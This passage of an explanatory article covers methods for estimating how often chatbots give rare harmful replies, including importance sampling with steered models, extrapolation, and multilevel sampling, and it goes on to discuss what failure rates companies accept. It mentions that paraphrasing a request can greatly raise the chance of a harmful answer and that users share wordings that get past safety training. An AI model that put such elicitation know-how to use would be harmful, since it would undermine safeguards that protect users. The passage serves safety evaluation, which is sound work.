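No prompt in the test failed much more than 1% of the time, but the forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is about 19%. This forecast depends heavily on a few prompts. If the highest score had been −1.4 instead of −1.5, the line through the same two points would give 29%, and a score of −1.6 would give 11%.

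To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write up to 100,000 requests for harmful technical information on each of 19 topics. For four Anthropic models, two of which had not been trained as assistants, they calculated the chance that each request would produce one particular harmful sentence. Then they used the results from 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest chance among 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

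The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. This difference matters because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The simpler method probably does worse because ordinary prompts determine most of the curve's shape, but the forecast depends only on its far end.

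On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method did better at forecasting the share of prompts whose elicitation probability would exceed a threshold such as 50%. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 6, compared with about 4,500 for the bell curve.

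A smaller experiment came closer to what a deployer wants to know. The researchers sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful harmful information, however the rest of the reply was worded. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for assuming that the worst prompt in the test would remain the worst. But this experiment extended to only 10,000 prompts and covered relatively high probabilities, which are easier to forecast.

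None of the tests extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues think that forecasts for billions of prompts would need only slightly more extrapolation. This seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 prompts to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, and the forecast error caused by any error in its slope grows with the distance.

The line also depends on where the prompts came from. *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) suggests that the trend may have more to do with how harmful the prompts in a dataset are than with how one model behaves in a given situation. If so, a line fitted to requests written by Claude may not apply to requests written by people. A deployer could instead fit the line to real prompts, such as those it collects for deployment simulation.

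### Sampling from a model made to fail

Extrapolation starts from elicitation probabilities, but most harmful behaviour takes too many forms for researchers to measure it by calculating the probability of a single sentence. They can instead use importance sampling, which draws replies from a model altered to fail often and then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

Let p(x) be the chance that the real model writes reply x, q(x) the chance that the altered model writes it, and h(x) be 1 if the reply is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(x)·h(x) over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

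Σ p(x)·h(x) = Σ q(x)·(p(x)/q(x))·h(x).

The right-hand side is what we would get, on average, by drawing replies from the altered model and counting each failure as p(x)/q(x), the reply's weight, instead of as one. The altered model must have some chance of writing every failure the real model could write, or the sum will leave some out.

Suppose a prompt can produce only two offensive replies, A and B. The real model writes A with probability 0.00008 and B with probability 0.00002, so the elicitation probability is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The altered model writes A 20% of the time and B 10% of the time. The weight of A is then 0.00008 / 0.2 = 0.0004, and the weight of B is 0.00002 / 0.1 = 0.0002. In 100 replies from the altered model, we would expect 20 As and 10 Bs, which gives an estimate of

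(20 × 0.0004 + 10 × 0.0002) / 100 = 0.0001.

A hundred replies from the real model would have had a 99% chance of containing neither insult.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies worst-case behaviour in AI, had earlier posed the general problem of low-probability estimation, which is to estimate the chance that a model's output has some property when that chance is too small to detect by ordinary sampling. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests estimation methods on tiny models with one to four layers. The model always chose its most likely next token, and the researchers estimated how often random prompts would make it choose a particular one. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model.

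ARC compared importance sampling over prompts with "activation extrapolation", which doesn't need to find any failures. One version records the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, and splits each prompt's activations into two parts that it treats as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 1,000 real runs into a million artificial ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates, but ARC points out that it can't work when nobody can find a failing prompt. For example, it is easy to estimate the chance that a random input will make a cryptographic hash function give a chosen output, even though finding such an input is practically impossible.

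Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole replies from ordinary chat models. To make an altered model, they calculated the average difference between the real model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then added it to the activations while the model wrote. This technique, called steering, makes harmful replies more likely. They used a tenth of the prompts to choose how strongly to steer.

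The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method could estimate elicitation probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and its advantage over direct sampling was larger for rarer behaviour. But the checks on these estimates are weakest for the rarest failures. The researchers compared them with direct samples of 10,000 replies, which would contain only about one failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and left out prompts where the direct sample had none.

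The estimates also varied widely with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. One request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B, but the estimate for its most dangerous paraphrase was 28%. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates such gaps somewhat, though the researchers did get harmful replies sooner when they sampled from the riskiest paraphrases. A tiny elicitation probability for one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model will handle the same request safely when it is worded differently.

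### When the altered model fails differently

An altered model can fail often and still give a bad estimate. In the example with two insults, suppose it writes B 10% of the time, as before, but A only 0.1% of the time. The weight of A is now 0.00008 / 0.001 = 0.08. About 90% of samples of 100 replies will contain no As, and their estimates will be around 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. Most of the remaining samples will contain one A and give about 0.00082, eight times the true value. The estimates are right on average, but a deployer who runs the method once will probably conclude that the original model fails a fifth as often as it does.

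Long replies make this worse, because the weight of a reply is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 2% on each of 500 tokens, always in the same direction, the reply's weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 20,000. To limit this, Angell and colleagues could use the altered model for only the first few tokens and the real model for the rest. The later tokens then don't affect the weight, because their probabilities are the same as if the real model had written the whole reply.

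*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the failures of altered models resemble real ones. It drew 50 million replies from a small model for each of 20 prompts, which gave hundreds of genuine examples even of behaviours that occurred once in 100,000 replies. None of the methods tested was both efficient and faithful. When a prompt asked what "get sandbagged" means, the real model's rare profane replies were mostly attempted definitions that happened to include a swear word, whereas the steered model wrote strings of garbled obscenities. The most faithful approach was to train a model on genuine failures, but this requires finding many of them first, which is the work that importance sampling is supposed to avoid.

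A deployer can instead train the altered model without any examples of real failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust the model's parameters to make a failure more likely, and limit the adjustment if a few replies start to dominate the estimate. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as certain words appearing in a reply, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. With 128 replies per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. For a true probability of 1 in 100 million, that means between 1 in 1.6 billion and 1 in 6 million. This range is wide, but far more informative than finding no failures in 128 replies. The models were small, and the researchers chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently.

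### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Labs usually have a less safe version of a model, such as one from before safety training. Pernice and Aranguri blend that version's next-token scores with the real model's, measure how often several blends fail, and extend the trend to the real model. This requires no reweighting. Suppose a blend that is 40% real model fails 10% of the time, and one that is 60% real model fails 1% of the time. If the failure rate keeps falling tenfold with each further 20 percentage points, the real model fails 0.01% of the time.

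Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the test scores methods on whether they rank the requests correctly, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too low would score just as well. Pernice and Aranguri also acknowledge that they have only observed the straight-line trend, and that it may not hold elsewhere.

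Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, also checked the size of their estimates against direct sampling, and 37 of 41 were within a factor of three. They reverse the change that safety training made to the model's token probabilities, and go further, until failures are common. They then label a single batch of replies. The token probabilities of the failures in that batch show how fast the failure rate is changing, so they don't need to measure several blends. With up to about 1,000 labelled replies, the method could estimate failure rates as low as 1 in 100,000.

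Reichherzer and colleagues also tried importance sampling on the same batches. It was more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code, where all the failures took one form. For longer functions, which could fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off, and extrapolation avoided the largest errors. Offensive replies can also take many forms, which suggests that a deployer should run both methods and investigate if the estimates differ.

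### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Multilevel sampling breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a grader scores how hostile a reply is, and a severe threat counts as a failure. The researcher finds the score that only a tenth of replies exceed, generates more replies above that score, and finds the score that only a tenth of *those* exceed. After six such steps, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. In general, if F₁, F₂ and so on are increasingly severe events and the last is the failure,

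P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(failure | Fₘ₋₁),

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance that a reply severe enough for F₁ is also severe enough for F₂. With 1,000 independent replies at each of the six levels, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 18 million ordinary replies. Real savings are smaller, because researchers usually get new replies by modifying old ones, so the replies resemble each other.

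The method needs a score that rises before the failure happens. Xun and colleagues point out that many failures are all-or-nothing, since a reply either contains a slur or it doesn't. A model can also go from a polite reply to a dangerous one, such as a confident answer that gives the wrong drug dose, with no intermediate stage. Steps that lead towards hostile language will never reach that failure.

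Liu and colleagues apply the idea while the model is still writing. They pause it at set points, use its activations to group similar partial replies, and divide the available samples among the groups. A partial reply that seems likely to end in failure might have a weight of 0.01. The program could copy it ten times, give each copy a weight of 0.001, and let the model continue each one differently. It drops some of the ordinary partial replies and transfers their weight to others like them. The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that fail.

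Because the real model writes every token, the estimate doesn't depend on an altered model failing in the same ways. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the partial replies, though a bad grouping makes it noisier. The deployer can also reuse the replies if it changes its definition of a failure. But if the activations give no early sign of a failure, the method has little advantage over direct sampling.

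Outsiders usually can't see a model's activations or token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies multilevel sampling to prompts, changing them step by step and using only the replies. With as few as 200 replies, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, would write extremely long answers. But their program builds prompts from randomly chosen tokens, so the prompts look nothing like what people type. The researchers describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

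### Errors that better sampling cannot fix

All these methods estimate how often a grader would flag the model's replies, so false alarms can swamp rare failures, as they do when a deployer searches its logs. With importance sampling, a single false alarm can swamp the estimate. Suppose a prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the altered model fails 30% of the time. The altered model then writes harmless replies about 70% as often as the real model does, so a typical harmless reply has a weight of about 1.4. Wrongly flagging one such reply in a sample of 500 adds 1.4 / 500, or about 0.003, to an estimate that should be 0.0001. The sample contains only about 150 flagged replies, so people can read them all, starting with those that have the largest weights. This removes false alarms but doesn't find harmful replies that the grader missed.

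The choice of prompts can matter even more. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 draws a harmful reply half the time, perhaps because it is in a language poorly covered in safety training, and no other prompt ever fails. The failure rate is then 5 per million turns, or 5,000 in a billion. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. If it includes none, importance sampling can correctly estimate a failure rate of zero for every prompt tested. Extrapolation won't help either, because the scores of the ordinary prompts contain no information about the dangerous ones.

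Rare failures are also harder to estimate in longer conversations. Angell and colleagues tested only single turns and models that don't reason before answering. They propose adding a simulated user to cover longer conversations.

Prompts change after release too, particularly when people share a wording that gets past the model's safety training. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts on prompts of a different kind from those used to fit the line. They suggest that deployers keep measuring the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic and refit the line as new prompts arrive. This would catch gradual changes. It would also shorten the extrapolation, because the deployer would have far more prompts to fit the line to than before release.

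## What rate of harmful replies is acceptable

A deployer has to decide whether its chatbot's failure rate is low enough, regardless of how it estimated that rate. Companies make this decision with every release but rarely publish the limit they used.

### Safety bars without numbers

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than its predecessor, but decided that the model still "meets our safety bar". It gave no figure for the bar alongside that forecast, so readers can't tell whether 0.07% of turns is just under the limit or far below it. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it runs its challenging prompts without filters to check that the model itself meets the bar, but again gives no number.

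Developers' published safety frameworks don't fill this gap, because they mostly concern catastrophes, such as help with building weapons. Many also set their limits using words like "severe" that nobody can measure. The August 2025 framework from xAI (2025), the company that makes Grok, contained two numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. xAI (2025) kept both limits in December. They restrict only test scores, not failure rates in production, and don't cover insults, bad medical advice or most other failures that ordinary users meet.

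The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the limits "near-meaningless" and points out that xAI didn't report whether it had met the limit on restricted questions. xAI also played down the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant, although the framework made no exception for coding models. A published limit isn't much of a constraint if the company can decide after the test that it doesn't apply.

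In June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one modelled on the EU's code of practice. xAI now judges each risk against "risk tiers" with "safety margins", and its rules for doing so contain no numbers.

### The same failures as a rate and as a count

OpenAI replayed old conversations to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 8.6 harassing replies per 100,000 turns. At that rate, more than 99.99% of turns would contain no harassment, but a billion turns would still produce 86,000 harassing replies before any filters removed some of them. A company defending its chatbot will probably quote the percentage, while a critic will probably quote the number of harassing replies.

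People often react more strongly to counts than to rates. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi, students rated a disease that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. The students seem to have paid more attention to the number of deaths than to the size of the group.

A count of failures can't show whether a chatbot is unusually bad unless we also know its traffic, because a service with twice the traffic will have twice the failures at the same rate. We also need the traffic to work out how many people a given failure rate affects. It helps to report the chance that one user meets a failure as well. At 26 turns a week, the average for ChatGPT in July 2025, a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 gives each user about a 0.2% chance of a harassing reply in a week and an 11% chance in a year, if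 failures are independent. Many people who aren't troubled by the rate per reply might be troubled by the yearly chance.

### No worse than the previous model

The easiest standard to apply is that a new model should fail no more often than the one it replaces, because a deployer can compare two models more reliably than it can measure either one's failure rate. This standard also avoids withholding a better model because it isn't perfect, which would leave users with the old model's higher failure rate.

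But small increases can accumulate. Suppose each new model fails 10% more often than the last, a difference too small for the deployer's tests to detect. After eight releases, the failure rate has more than doubled, although every model passed. OpenAI's measured rate of hateful replies more than tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, though it fell at one point in between. Comparing each model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor would prevent this drift.

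The standard also assumes that the old model was acceptable. GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of OpenAI's tests for users under 18. Five weeks later, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. The group used different tests and may not have tested the same model. The two results are compatible, because a model can improve on its predecessor and still be unsafe for children.

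Mowshowitz makes a related objection about GPT-6.2, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. If tests become more misleading as models improve, and people give models harder tasks, an unchanged score means safety is falling behind. The argument was mainly about agents, but it seems to apply to chatbots too when people start trusting them with more serious decisions.

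### No worse than what the user would have done instead

Without chatbots, people would take their questions to a search engine, a friend or a doctor, or not ask at all. Reiter argues in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that a person who switches from TikTok to ChatGPT or Gemini for health information is probably safer, because anyone can post almost anything on TikTok, whereas engineers can reduce a chatbot's errors. On this view, a failure rate that looks bad in isolation could still be an improvement on the source a person would otherwise have used.
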